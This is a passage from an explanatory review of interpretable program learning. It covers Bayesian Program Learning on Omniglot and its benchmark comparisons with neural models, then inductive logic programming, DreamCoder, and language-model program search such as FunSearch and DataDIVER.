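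In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) accept that such strong assumptions are "controversial", but argue that they had so far been necessary for learning from only a few alphabets. They add that people don't learn to write from scratch either, because they already know a good deal about how pens and drawing work. This is a reasonable defence of BPL as a model of human learning, but the assumptions mean that BPL's designers chose much of what makes its programs readable before any learning took place.

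### From an image back to a program

To learn a new character, the program works backward from the image I to find the types ψ and drawings θ with the highest posterior probability, p(ψ, θ | I). There are far too many combinations to try them all. Lake and colleagues found general-purpose sampling slow and liable to get stuck, so their program first makes quick guesses from the image and then improves the best ones.

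The program first thins the lines of the T to a width of one pixel. It marks the ends and junctions as nodes and the lines between them as edges. A clean T has four nodes (the two ends of the bar, the foot of the stem and the junction) and three edges. Thinning often produces spurious junctions. To remove them, the program draws the largest circle that fits inside the original ink around each node, and merges nodes whose circles connect.

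Next, an imaginary pen takes random walks over this skeleton until it has covered every edge. It starts at a node with probability proportional to 1/u^γ, where u is the number of undrawn edges at that node. If γ is 1, the pen starts at each of the three ends of the T with probability 0.3 and at the junction with probability 0.1.

Suppose the pen starts at the left end of the bar and reaches the junction. The probability of each possible move is proportional to exp(−λ × angle), so sharp turns are less likely. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees and going back over a line as one of 90 degrees. For two illustrative values of λ, the probabilities are:

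| Next move | Angle | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on along the bar | 0° | 57.6% | 88.7% |
| Lift the pen | 45° | 23.4% | 9.3% |
| Turn down the stem | 90° | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Go back over the left half | 90° | 9.5% | 1.0% |

The program picks new values of λ and γ before each walk, so some walks go mostly straight and others turn often. It stops when it has 150 candidate drawings or 100 different strokes.

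The most likely walk from the left end draws the whole bar, lifts the pen and then draws the stem, either down from the junction or up from the foot. The program smooths these strokes and searches for the best way to divide them into sub-strokes by adding, removing and moving pauses. It matches each sub-stroke to a primitive, and the resulting curve must stay within three pixels of the original path.

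The program now has a large set of complete candidates. It improves the stroke order of the ten best, scores them with the prior, p(θ | ψ) × p(ψ), and keeps five. A T with its stem drawn downwards should score better than one with its stem drawn upwards, because downward strokes are more common in the background drawings.

The remaining steps take more computation, so the program applies them only to these five. It adjusts their control points, sizes, positions, blur and noise to raise the full score, which now includes the match to the original pixels. It then tries every order and direction of the strokes. The two strokes of a T give 2! × 2² = 8 possibilities, and five strokes give 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840. With more than five strokes, it tries only a random selection. Finally, it chooses the best relations between strokes, and splits or merges strokes as long as the score improves.

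The five programs approximate the whole posterior, each weighted by its score. In one example from Lake and colleagues, the logarithms of the five scores are −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723. The gap of 88 between the best two makes the best program about 10³⁸ times as probable as the next, so it has practically all the weight. The ratio is this large because small differences in fit add up over thousands of pixels.

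One drawing also leaves some doubt about the shape the writer intended. So for each of the five programs, the computer runs 200 rounds of random sampling, the same general kind Bayesian Rule Lists use, and keeps ten slightly different versions of the type that could have produced the drawing.

### Recognising a second example

In one-shot classification, the computer sees one image of each of 20 unfamiliar characters from the same alphabet. It then has to decide which of them a new image shows. For each candidate image I, it calculates how well the programs fitted to I explain the new image J:

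log p(J | I) ≈ log Σᵢ wᵢ × max_θ [ p(J | θ) × (1/10) Σₖ p(θ | ψᵢₖ) ]

Here i runs over the five programs, wᵢ is the weight of program i, and k runs over its ten versions. The maximum over θ lets the computer shift, resize and bend the character's strokes to fit J. The score falls if it bends them more than people usually do, and for any ink that the strokes do not account for. In the same published example, the new image of the right character scored −646, and images of two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794.

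Redrawing cannot change the number of strokes or the way they join. Suppose the first example of a 7 has no crossbar and the second does. The fitted program has no stroke for the bar, so it can only treat the bar's ink as noise. If the bar covers 60 pixels and ε is 0.01, this lowers the score by about 276. The right answer can still score highest, but by a smaller margin.

The computer also runs the comparison the other way, with programs fitted to J that it redraws to fit I. The complete score is

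log p(J | I) + log p(I | J) − log p(I)

With exact calculations, both directions would rank the candidates identically. But the search is approximate, and Lake and colleagues found in pilot tests that combining the two worked better. Some invented numbers show how the combination can change the answer:

| Candidate | log p(J given I) | log p(I given J) | log p(I) | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
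| First | −690 | −800 | −500 | −990 |
| Second | −700 | −540 | −560 | −680 |

The first candidate scores slightly higher if the computer only redraws the candidates to fit the new image. But in the other direction, programs fitted to the new image explain the first candidate very badly, so the second candidate scores higher overall.

This thoroughness takes a lot of computation. Each pair of images needs five refits in each direction, so a choice among 20 candidates takes 200 refits. The main test has 400 such choices, or 80,000 refits, and the computer first has to fit programs to 800 images. The researchers do not report how long this took. According to *BPL model for one-shot learning*, the guide to the published code, most experiments need a cluster of processors to finish in a reasonable time. A fast mode skips the detailed fitting of strokes to the image, but it is much cruder, and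 the published results did not rely on it.

### Drawing new examples and new characters

The computer can also use a fitted program to write a new example of a character by keeping the type and running the drawing stage again with fresh noise.

For this task the model keeps ten programs instead of five. If it chose among them by their posterior weights, it would use the best one almost every time, whereas people draw the same character in different ways. Lake and colleagues therefore replaced the weights with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, according to rank, which gives the best program about a 34 per cent chance of being chosen. They attribute the lopsided weights more to the model than to the search, so the new weights manually correct the model's probabilities.

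Inventing a completely new character needs another correction. Because the prior chooses stroke shapes separately, its characters have too many overlapping strokes, and some run off the edge of the image. The researchers adjusted the prior to

p̄(ψ) ∝ p(ψ) × [f₁(ψ) × f₂(ψ)] / [g₁(ψ) × g₂(ψ)]

The functions f₁ and f₂ measure how common a character's amount of overlap and its overall size are in real drawings, and g₁ and g₂ measure the same for the model's samples. If some amount of overlap is three times as common in the samples as in real drawings, the model cuts the probability of characters with that much overlap to a third.

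An extended version of BPL can generate new letters in the style of an alphabet. It fits programs to ten example letters, stores their strokes and usually reuses them. After N strokes, the next one copies a particular stroke already used m times with probability m / (N + α), and is new with probability α / (N + α). The researchers set α to 0.001, so after ten strokes the chance of a new one is about 1 in 10,000. New letters therefore consist almost entirely of old strokes in new combinations, although the program is not allowed to reuse all the strokes of any one example.

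### What a person can read in a fitted program

A person can read off the number and order of the strokes, and the path, direction and starting point of each. The primitives have numbers instead of names, but anyone can plot one and see that it is, for example, a short hook. When the computer rejects a match, a person can compare the redrawn strokes with the image and see which ink the strokes failed to cover. The smallest parts are pen movements, so the model can be interpreted at a finer level than the object detectors built on And-Or graphs, whose smallest parts are numerical templates.

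However, BPL must infer the order and direction of the strokes, because an image contains neither. Feinman and Lake compare BPL's programs with the way people drew the characters. People divided one character into strokes consistently, but BPL's division looks implausible in two of nine images. People divided another character in several ways, but BPL divided it the same way all nine times. Feinman and Lake use these examples to show the advantages of their own model, so the examples do not indicate how often such errors occur.

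The programs cannot represent other features at all. Lake and colleagues list parallel lines, symmetry, optional elements such as the crossbar of a 7, and connections between the end of one stroke and another stroke. For a capital D, the program can record that the curve starts at the top of the stem, but not that it should finish at the bottom. In a T, every attachment point along the bar has the same prior probability, so the program may put the stem in the middle without representing that a T is symmetrical.

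### Moving to a new domain

BPL can transfer fairly easily to other handwritten symbols. *One-shot Compositional Data Generation for Low Resource Handwritten Text Recognition* (2021) describes training BPL on Omniglot and then using it to generate extra examples of symbols from a handwritten cipher.

Other kinds of data would require new versions of nearly everything the researchers wrote by hand. Thinning and random walks only make sense for line drawings, and the ink model only describes pens. For speech, Lake and colleagues suggest building words from syllables and syllables from phonemes, with a model of how the mouth produces each sound. Their earlier prototype learned spoken words from reusable parts but did not model the mouth. They also mention tools, vehicles and furniture, which would need richer programs that describe what the parts are for. Objects such as chairs also have no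 obvious equivalent of a pen recording.

Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, later removed the need for recordings by training neural networks to infer strokes from images alone. Their system also avoids BPL's slow search but is less accurate at one-shot classification. Like BPL, it has strokes built in, so it can only describe an image as a series of curves.

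## What tests on handwritten characters showed

Lake and colleagues built Omniglot to test more than recognition. They set five tasks and challenged others to match people on all of them with a single model:

- one-shot classification: recognise a new drawing of a character after seeing one example;
- parsing: divide a character into strokes, in order;
- new examples: draw the character again;
- new characters for an alphabet: invent a letter that fits with a few given ones;
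- free invention: make up a character without a model alphabet.

Of the dataset's 1,623 characters, 964 belong to the 30 background alphabets. The tests draw on the other 20 alphabets.

### Recognising a character after one example

Forty people took the classification test online, choosing among 20 characters from one alphabet each time.

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 95% |
| Comparing the shapes directly, without training | 38.8% |
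| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Siamese network, with augmented training data | 8.0% |
| People | at most 4.5% |
| BPL | 3.3% |
| BPL without learning to learn | 11.0% |
| BPL without compositionality | 14.0% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, and a Siamese network uses two copies of one network to compare two images. The measured human error rate is an upper limit because participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

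BPL's error rate of 3.3 per cent is 13 errors in 400 choices. With so few errors, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 5.5 per cent, so BPL was about as good as people, but the test can't show that it was better. The simple network made about 54 errors, far too large a difference to be due to chance.

The last two rows are ablations, in which the researchers reran the test with one part of BPL removed. Without learning to learn, BPL lost what it had learned from the background alphabets about how drawings of one character vary. Without compositionality, it had to represent every character as a single stroke. It then did no better than the simple network, even though it still had its model of pen and ink, so the pen-and-ink model alone does not explain BPL's success. Lake and colleagues attribute BPL's lead over the networks to its model of how people produce characters,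 but they did not run the classification test with that model removed. BPL also differed from the networks in other ways, such as training on pen recordings.

The researchers then cut the background training to five alphabets, which is closer to the number a person might know. BPL's error rate rose only to 4.3 per cent with one set of five and 4.0 per cent with another, while the simple network's rose to 24.0 and 22.3 per cent.

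### Could judges spot the machine?

For the other four tasks, Lake and colleagues used "visual Turing tests". In the test of new examples, a judge saw nine drawings of a character by people beside nine by BPL, and had to pick the machine's set. Judges who could not tell the difference would be right 50 per cent of the time. For parsing, judges compared films of a person and of BPL drawing the same character.

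| Task | Judges right about BPL | Without learning to learn | Without compositionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | 52% | 80% | 65% |
| Parsing | 59% | 71% | not tested |
| New characters for an alphabet | 49% | 69% | not tested |
| Free invention | 51% | 64% | 68% |

Only 3 of 48 judges could reliably tell BPL's new examples from those drawn by people. Parsing was its weakest task. Judges identified the machine's drawings 71 per cent of the time when a version of BPL drew the strokes in random order and direction, which shows that the full model had learned something about how people write.

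The 49 per cent for new letters is less impressive than it looks, because about half of the 35 judges could tell the two sets apart. Eight were reliably right and 10 were reliably wrong, so their answers cancelled out in the average. The judges who were reliably wrong could see a difference between the sets but guessed the wrong source.

BPL's result on free invention depended on a correction to its prior that reuses strokes from background characters. Judges were right 51 per cent of the time with this correction, and 57 per cent of the time when BPL sampled characters directly from the prior. Lake and colleagues have put all four tests online for anyone to try.

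### Why later scores were hard to compare

Within a few years, several neural networks had error rates close to BPL's, but mostly on an easier test. In their 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues trace this easier test to a 2016 paper by Oriol Vinyals and others, who made three changes. The 20 characters in each choice now came from different alphabets, so a network could often rule out candidates by their general style. The number of characters used for background training grew from 964 to 1,200. The researchers also rotated every character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotation as another character, for a total of 4,800.

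To measure the effect, Lake and colleagues retrained a leading method, prototypical networks, under several conditions. A prototypical network converts each image into a list of numbers and gives a new image the label of the example whose numbers are closest. It trains on thousands of practice problems of the same form as the test.

| Choices | Background training | Errors of prototypical networks |
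|---|---|---|
| Between alphabets | 4,800 characters, including rotated copies | 4.0% |
| Within an alphabet | 3,856 characters, including rotated copies | 6.0% |
| Within an alphabet | 964 characters (the original test) | 13.7% |
| Within an alphabet | Five alphabets, average of two sets | 30.1% |

The first row alone would suggest that the network had caught up with people and BPL. On the original test, it made four times as many errors as BPL, and with five alphabets about seven times as many. Another neural model, the variational homoencoder, went from 4.8 per cent between alphabets to 18.7 per cent on the original test. (The progress report's discussion gives BPL's error rate as 4.5 per cent, which is the human figure. Its table has 3.3.)

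The network described in *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati, 2017) had already beaten BPL on choices within an alphabet, with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. It takes eight small glimpses of each of two images, alternating between them, and uses what it has found so far to choose where to take the next glimpse. Its training used rotated copies as extra characters and random distortions of the images, and Shyam and colleagues found such augmentation critical. Lake and colleagues accept random distortions as a rough substitute for what human vision already provides. They object more to the rotated copies, since most people learn to read and write with only one or a few alphabets.

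### Neural and hybrid models on the original test

In the 2019 report, the recursive cortical network had the lowest error rate of the neural models trained without extra characters, at 7.3 per cent. This network has some representation of parts built in. Two later models came closer to BPL.

Feinman and Lake kept BPL's strokes, its distinction between types and tokens, and its pen-and-ink model, but replaced most of its prior with three neural networks. One chooses where the next stroke starts, another chooses its path, and the third decides whether the character is finished. All three take as input what has been drawn so far, so each stroke can depend on the earlier ones. On the original test, this hybrid made 23 errors (5.7 per cent), while BPL made 13. The hybrid sometimes joins strokes sloppily, and Feinman and Lake attribute BPL's better score to its explicit rules for joining them.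 They add that BPL needed "significantly more hand-design".

They applied the hybrid to four of the five tasks, leaving out new characters for a given alphabet, but ran no visual Turing tests. Feinman's *Structure and Emergence in Human Concepts* also reports a correlation of 0.65 between the model and people's ability to tell characters apart.

The other model, from Polis and Ilin's *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), does not use strokes. It uses attention layers, which let every part of an input affect how the network processes every other part. The network compares the parts of each character with one another and then with the parts of the other character. With the original 30 alphabets and no rotated copies, it made 2.5 per cent errors, or 10 in 400. It and BPL both made so few errors that their results are effectively level.

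Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, but their program used extra information to get it. The 400 choices come in groups of 20 test images, one for each character, and for this score the program had to match every image in a group to a different character. If two images looked most like the same character, the program had to match one of them to another character. BPL and the human participants judged each image separately, so the perfect score is not comparable with theirs.

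With only five background alphabets, the network had an error rate of 21 per cent, five times BPL's. Adding rotated copies of the letters cut this to 4.9 per cent, close to BPL's average of 4.2. The objection to rotated copies is weaker here, because rotating the letters of five alphabets adds no new handwriting. Rotation does assume that a letter turned on its side is a plausible new letter, but BPL's designers built far more knowledge about pens into BPL. However, Polis and Ilin used ten further alphabets to decide when to stop training, apparently in the five-alphabet runs too, so the network may have benefited from somewhat more data than the five alphabets.

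They also tried giving the network the pen's path, as a series of points, instead of the image. Its error rate on the original test rose from 2.5 to 14.5 per cent. So pen data do not help every learner, although this version of the network also lacked the convolutional layers that help with images.

### Drawing without a pen model

In 2019, Lake and colleagues judged that neural networks had made less progress on the creative tasks. Some networks drew blurred strokes, and others varied a character too much or too little. The researchers doubted that such drawings would pass a visual Turing test, but nobody had run one on them.

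Neural generators have improved since then. *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (2022) introduced a way to score new examples by how recognisable they are and how much they vary, and found some networks that came close to people on both. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) extended the comparison to 1,320 trained models on Omniglot. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, came closest to human drawings. However, a set of drawings could match people's on both measures and still contain an odd join that a judge in a visual Turing test would notice. Differences in training data also affect these comparisons. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) holds back only three characters from each alphabet for testing, so its models have trained on the rest of every test alphabet.

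Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, used human judges. Their method uses neither background alphabets nor a pen model. It covers the ink of a single example with about ten overlapping oval clouds of points. To compare two characters, it counts the points that overlap and subtracts 1.4 times the number that do not. To draw, it generates hundreds of variations from the clouds, trains a small neural network on them and thins the network's output into lines.

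The method was much worse than BPL at recognition, choosing wrongly 29 per cent of the time within an alphabet. But its drawings were convincing. Twenty judges correctly told them from human drawings 57.5 per cent of the time for new examples, 52 per cent for new characters for an alphabet and 47.5 per cent for freely invented characters. Zou and Kurtz conclude that a model can do well on these tasks without representing how people draw.

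Zou and Kurtz's test was easier to pass than the original. Each judge saw only ten pairs per task, with four drawings in a set, for a total of 200 answers per task. The original test of BPL's new examples used nine drawings in a set and collected about 2,350 answers. Zou and Kurtz's judges did better than chance on new examples, but the result still weakens the argument that only a model of strokes could produce human-looking characters.

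### Results from 2026

Recent work still uses Omniglot, but rarely in its original form. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pools all 1,623 characters and re-splits them at random, with 1,298 for training, so most test characters come from alphabets that also supplied training characters. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) lists earlier results for choosing among 20 characters after one example. The latest exact scores in its list correspond to error rates of 2.4 per cent in 2018 and 1.3 per cent in 2022, both lower than its own method's. As Polis and Ilin point out, most published scores are for the easier task of choosing among characters from different alphabets, so these results do not show that newer methods outperform BPL.

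In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on the general-purpose AI models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models pairs of Omniglot images and asked whether both images in a pair showed the same character. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Second image | GPT-5.2 correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same size and angle | 98.8% | 96.7% |
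| Smaller | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Rotated by 10 to 90 degrees | 75.6% | 76.9% |

With printed Latin letters, both models were right about 99 per cent of the time when the second image was smaller, so familiarity with the script made a large difference. Two worked examples also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on rotated Malayalam characters from 34 to 85 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both systems. The scores cannot be compared with BPL's, because the matching pairs used copies of one drawing, whereas one-shot classification requires recognising a character drawn by a different person.

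### What the built-in structure was worth

One reading of these results is that BPL showed the value of building structure into a learner. The ablations support this, as does the small drop in accuracy with five alphabets. The stroke-based system of Liang and colleagues provides further evidence. After training only on handwritten digits, it could redraw Omniglot characters almost perfectly, so knowledge of strokes carries over from one kind of drawing to another. When the researchers replaced its explicit curves with a neural network, its drawings became blurred or incomplete.

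The other reading is that the researchers built the structure of a single domain into BPL and then tested it on that domain. The title of one of the critical commentaries that Lake and colleagues cite, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, describes the alternative approach well.

Polis and Ilin's recognition result supports the critics, because a network with no knowledge of pens did as well as BPL when given 30 alphabets. BPL's structure reduced the amount of data it needed, but when data were scarce, adding rotated copies let the network make up most of the difference with almost no human effort. The case for BPL is stronger on the full set of tasks. Polis and Ilin's network can only compare images, Feinman and Lake's hybrid did four tasks but without judges to evaluate the results, and Zou and Kurtz's method left out parsing and was poor at recognition. None of them matched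 BPL's results on all five tasks.

The models that need less hand-design are also less interpretable. Polis and Ilin can show which regions of two characters their network matched, and these are often the same strokes, but the final score comes from the network's weights. In Feinman and Lake's hybrid, a person can still follow every stroke, but three neural networks now determine how likely the model considers each one.

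## Learning more general programs

Every BPL program runs the same drawing procedure with different strokes, so the learner never has to learn a loop or a condition. More general learners search a whole programming language for a program that sorts lists, edits text or predicts how an object will move. Their main problem is that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length.

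Suppose a language has 20 functions, and a program is a chain of calls to them. There are 8,000 chains of three calls, 3.2 million chains of five and about 4 quadrillion chains of twelve. A computer that tests a million programs per second would test all the chains of five in about three seconds, but the chains of twelve would take 130 years.

In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) estimate the work needed for a search as roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. Reducing either number can greatly shorten the search. If the learner could narrow the 20 functions to five likely ones at each step, it could test every remaining chain of twelve calls in about four minutes. If adding ten more powerful functions let it write the same program in six calls, the search would take about 12 minutes, even with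 30 functions to choose from.

### Rules about relations

Inductive logic programming, a field that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, learns rules about how things are related. The learner gets background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It looks for a set of rules H that satisfies

B ∪ H ⊨ E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ E⁻

In words, the background knowledge and the rules together must imply every positive example and none of the negative ones.

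*From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) illustrates this with the family from *The Simpsons*. Abe is Homer's father, Jacqueline is Marge's mother, and Homer and Marge are the parents of Lisa and Bart. The positive examples are the four pairs of grandparent and grandchild. Six people form 36 ordered pairs, and the learner treats the other 32 as negative examples. It starts with a rule that makes everyone a grandparent of everyone, then adds conditions:

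| X is a grandparent of Z if ... | Correct pairs | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 4 | 32 |
| X is the mother of some Y | 2 | 10 |
| X is the mother of Y, and Y is the father of Z | 0 | 0 |
| X is the mother of Y, and Y is the mother of Z | 2 | 0 |

The last rule finds Jacqueline's grandchildren, and a matching rule about fathers finds Abe's. In the usual notation, where the arrow means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and", the rule for Jacqueline is:

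```
grandparent(X,Z) ← mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z)
```

The rule for Abe has "father" in both places.

These rules fit all the data, but they don't cover paternal grandmothers because this family has none. Given a more varied family, the system in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) found a better solution. It invented a new relation linking mothers and fathers to their children, and defined a grandparent as someone two steps away along that relation. The system named the relation "pred1", and the reader has to work out that it means "parent".

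*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that the main systems differ in how they search. Ross Quinlan's FOIL (1990) searches from general rules to specific ones and adds one rule at a time, much like greedy covering. Muggleton's Progol (1995) takes one positive example, builds the most specific rule that explains it, and considers only rules more general than that one. Metagol fills in templates that the user supplies, such as P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), which gives the grandparent rule when Q and R both stand for "parent".

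*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) presents Popper, a current system that generates a complete set of rules, tests it, and turns each failure into constraints on later attempts. If the rules miss a known grandparent, adding conditions to them cannot help, so Popper discards every more specific version. If they wrongly include someone, it discards every more general version.

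Popper can also cope with errors in the data. *HyDI* (2026) gives the cost that it then minimises:

cost = size of the rules + positive examples missed + negative examples wrongly included

If size counts every relation in a rule, including the one before the arrow, the two grandparent rules have a score of 6. With no rules, the score is only 4, one for each missed pair, so four examples are too few to justify the rules. With ten pairs of the same kinds, the rules would have the lower score.

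Even a small vocabulary makes the search enormous. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) considers eight relations about numbers and lists. If a rule can contain at most four relations and four variables, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules. A program can be any subset of these rules, so the number of possible programs has at least 958,000 digits.

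The program Shrinker uses the background knowledge to remove pointless rules before it looks at any examples. For example, no number is both odd and even, so a rule that requires both can never apply. Every odd number is an integer, so a rule that requires a number to be both odd and an integer has a redundant condition. In the best cases, ten seconds of this preparation cut Popper's learning time from over ten hours to two seconds.

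Rules can also refer to themselves, which lets a short program handle inputs of any length. Given the last letters of "machine", "learning" and "algorithm", a learner can find a program with two rules. The first applies when a word has only one letter left, and gives that letter as the answer. The second handles longer words by dropping the first letter and trying again:

```
last(A,B) ← tail(A,C), last(C,B)
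```

However, the learner can find this program only if someone supplies relations for the first letter of a word ("head"), the rest of the word ("tail") and a word with no letters ("empty"). Without "tail", it cannot express the solution, but too many irrelevant relations make the search unmanageable. Cropper and Dumančić say the field is often criticized for relying on handmade background knowledge, and this criticism still applies. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), the user supplies the vocabulary, restrictions on the form of the rules, and a list of simpler concepts for Popper to learn first, because learning the whole task as one program would make the search too large.

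Researchers now also use Popper alongside neural networks. *HyDI* sorts chemicals into classes. For each of the most specific classes, it uses either a deep network or a learned rule, depending on how well each performs. In *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), Popper learns a table of how relations combine, and a program uses this table to check the steps in a language model's reasoning.

### DreamCoder

DreamCoder extends its own programming language as it learns. It repeatedly cycles through three phases, called wake, abstraction and dreaming.

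In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, each defined by a few examples. A neural network estimates from the examples which functions are likely to help, and DreamCoder tests the most probable programs first. For each task x, it keeps up to five programs ρ with the highest values of

P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L)

L is the current library of functions. The first factor is the likelihood and the second is the prior, which favours programs that are short when written with this library.

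In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for code that several solutions share and turns it into a new function. It chooses the library that maximises

P(L) × ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L)

where the maximum is over different ways of rewriting each solution. As in the grammar for animal faces, an addition has to save more than it costs. Suppose three solutions contain the same fragment of 12 symbols, which takes 36 symbols to write out. Defining the fragment once takes 12 symbols, and if each call takes two, the total falls to 18. A fragment that appears only once is not worth defining.

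Rewriting matters because solutions can share an idea without sharing any text. One of DreamCoder's early programs doubles every number in a list, and another subtracts one from every number. DreamCoder rewrites both as the same loop with different operations inside, then turns the loop into a new function, which programmers know as "map". There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these programs, and DreamCoder stores them in a structure with a million nodes, which takes minutes to build.

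The dreaming phase trains the neural network. Half of the training data comes from tasks that DreamCoder has already solved. For the other half, DreamCoder assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new tasks, and solves those. This provides unlimited training data, although there are usually only 100 to 200 real tasks.

Sorting a list shows how the phases build on each other. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. Its sorting program takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The program has five calls, and the search for it took less than ten minutes. Written in the original language, it would have 32 calls, and finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

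Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains. Five of them have simple scores:

| Domain | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 108 test problems | 79.6% solved, up from 3.7% before learning |
| Drawing pictures with a pen | 160, half for testing | Nearly all test problems solved |
| Building towers of blocks | 107, half for testing | Nearly all test problems solved |
| Laws of physics and mathematical identities | 60 | 93% found from numerical data |
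| Basic programming exercises | 20 | All solved |

The other domains were list processing, curve fitting, and text patterns such as phone numbers. In text editing, the best program in a 2017 competition had solved 82.4 per cent of the problems, using a handmade library for each one. With the same computing time, DreamCoder solved 84.3 per cent using one library that it had learned. Removing either the neural network or the abstraction phase reduced the number of test problems DreamCoder could solve.

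The learned functions include recognisable routines for polygons, spirals, arches and staircases. In physics, DreamCoder learned a general inverse-square law and used it for both gravity and electric force. These examples are encouraging, but they do not show whether other people can read the code. The five-call sorting program makes sense only to a reader who understands the functions it calls, which are several layers deep and have no meaningful names. LILO, a successor, uses a language model to write a name and a short description for each learned function, which makes the library easier to read if the descriptions are right.

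The performance of program learners falls quickly as the programs they must learn become more complex, as Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*.

### Language models that propose programs

Large language models have trained on vast amounts of human code, so they can propose plausible programs in an ordinary language such as Python. Many of the proposals are wrong, so a separate checker has to run each one and score the result. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built a system called FunSearch around this loop:

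1. A person writes a scoring function and a simple starting program, usually with most of its code fixed.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier programs, favouring high scores and short code. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and asks the language model to write version 2.
3. The checker runs the new program. FunSearch discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.
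4. The loop repeats about a million times. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, and every four hours it replaces the worse half of the populations with copies of good programs from the rest.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, such that no three points lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. The goal is to find the largest one, which has four points on a three-by-three grid. FunSearch developed a function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed loop then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, this produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only 4 of 140 runs found it.

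While reading one of FunSearch's programs for a related problem, the researchers noticed that it treated the coordinates in a highly symmetrical way. They restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry and raised a lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets further, from 2.2184 to 2.2202. Before FunSearch, the bound had been 2.2180. The final improvement came from a set of 237,984 vectors, which a program of a few lines generates.

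The language model remains opaque. Researchers can study the finished program, but they can't tell from the model's weights why it proposed that program or which good programs it would never propose. The same is true of DreamCoder's neural network. This hardly matters for cap sets, because the checker can confirm that no three points lie on a line. It matters more when a program is meant to explain something, such as how people make choices, because many programs may fit the data and an opaque network determines which of them the researchers see.

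### Models of how people and animals learn

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses a language model to edit an existing program, giving it other programs and their scores as context. It can optimise for several goals at once. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to build DataDIVER, which searches for programs that predict behaviour. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier system based on FunSearch, which beat the best handcrafted models for three species.

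DataDIVER's data come from people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies that repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards. Each program receives the last choice and its reward, updates its memory, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice. Its score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the choices the subjects made.

In the first stage, the search only tries to raise this score. The best programs beat the handcrafted models by 5.8 percentage points on the human data and by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the animal data. On average, they did as well as recurrent neural networks, which are the usual opaque alternative. But they were also long and repetitive. Their Halstead effort, an estimate of how much work a programmer needs to understand a program, averaged 12.7 times that of the handcrafted models. The formula is

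effort = N log₂ η × (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)

N is the total number of operators and operands (the things operators act on), and η is the number of distinct ones. The program has η₁ distinct operators and η₂ distinct operands, and N₂ is the number of times operands appear. The measure does not depend on meaning, so replacing each variable name with its own random letter would not change it.

The second stage shortens the programs while keeping at least 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the best program's lead over the handcrafted model. Another language model then rewrites the code with clearer names and comments, and an automatic test checks that its behaviour is unchanged. The simplest programs averaged 59 per cent of the handcrafted models' Halstead effort. Of 58 programs from both stages, 54 predicted choices significantly better than the handcrafted models.

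Kasenberg and colleagues found the programs with the 50 per cent limit easy to understand, and those with the 75 per cent limit understandable with moderate effort. They often could not fully understand the programs with the 90 per cent limit. They were experts judging their own system's output, so other readers might find even the simple programs hard.

The experts also misread one of the simple-looking rules at first, and they had to experiment on the code as well as read it to find their mistake. In the programs for the human data, an option's value seemed to change gradually with each reward, as in standard theories. When the researchers removed parts of the code, they found that the programs could instead replace the old value with the latest reward. This version made the surprising prediction that the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice but earlier rewards encourage them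 to switch, and the data confirmed it.

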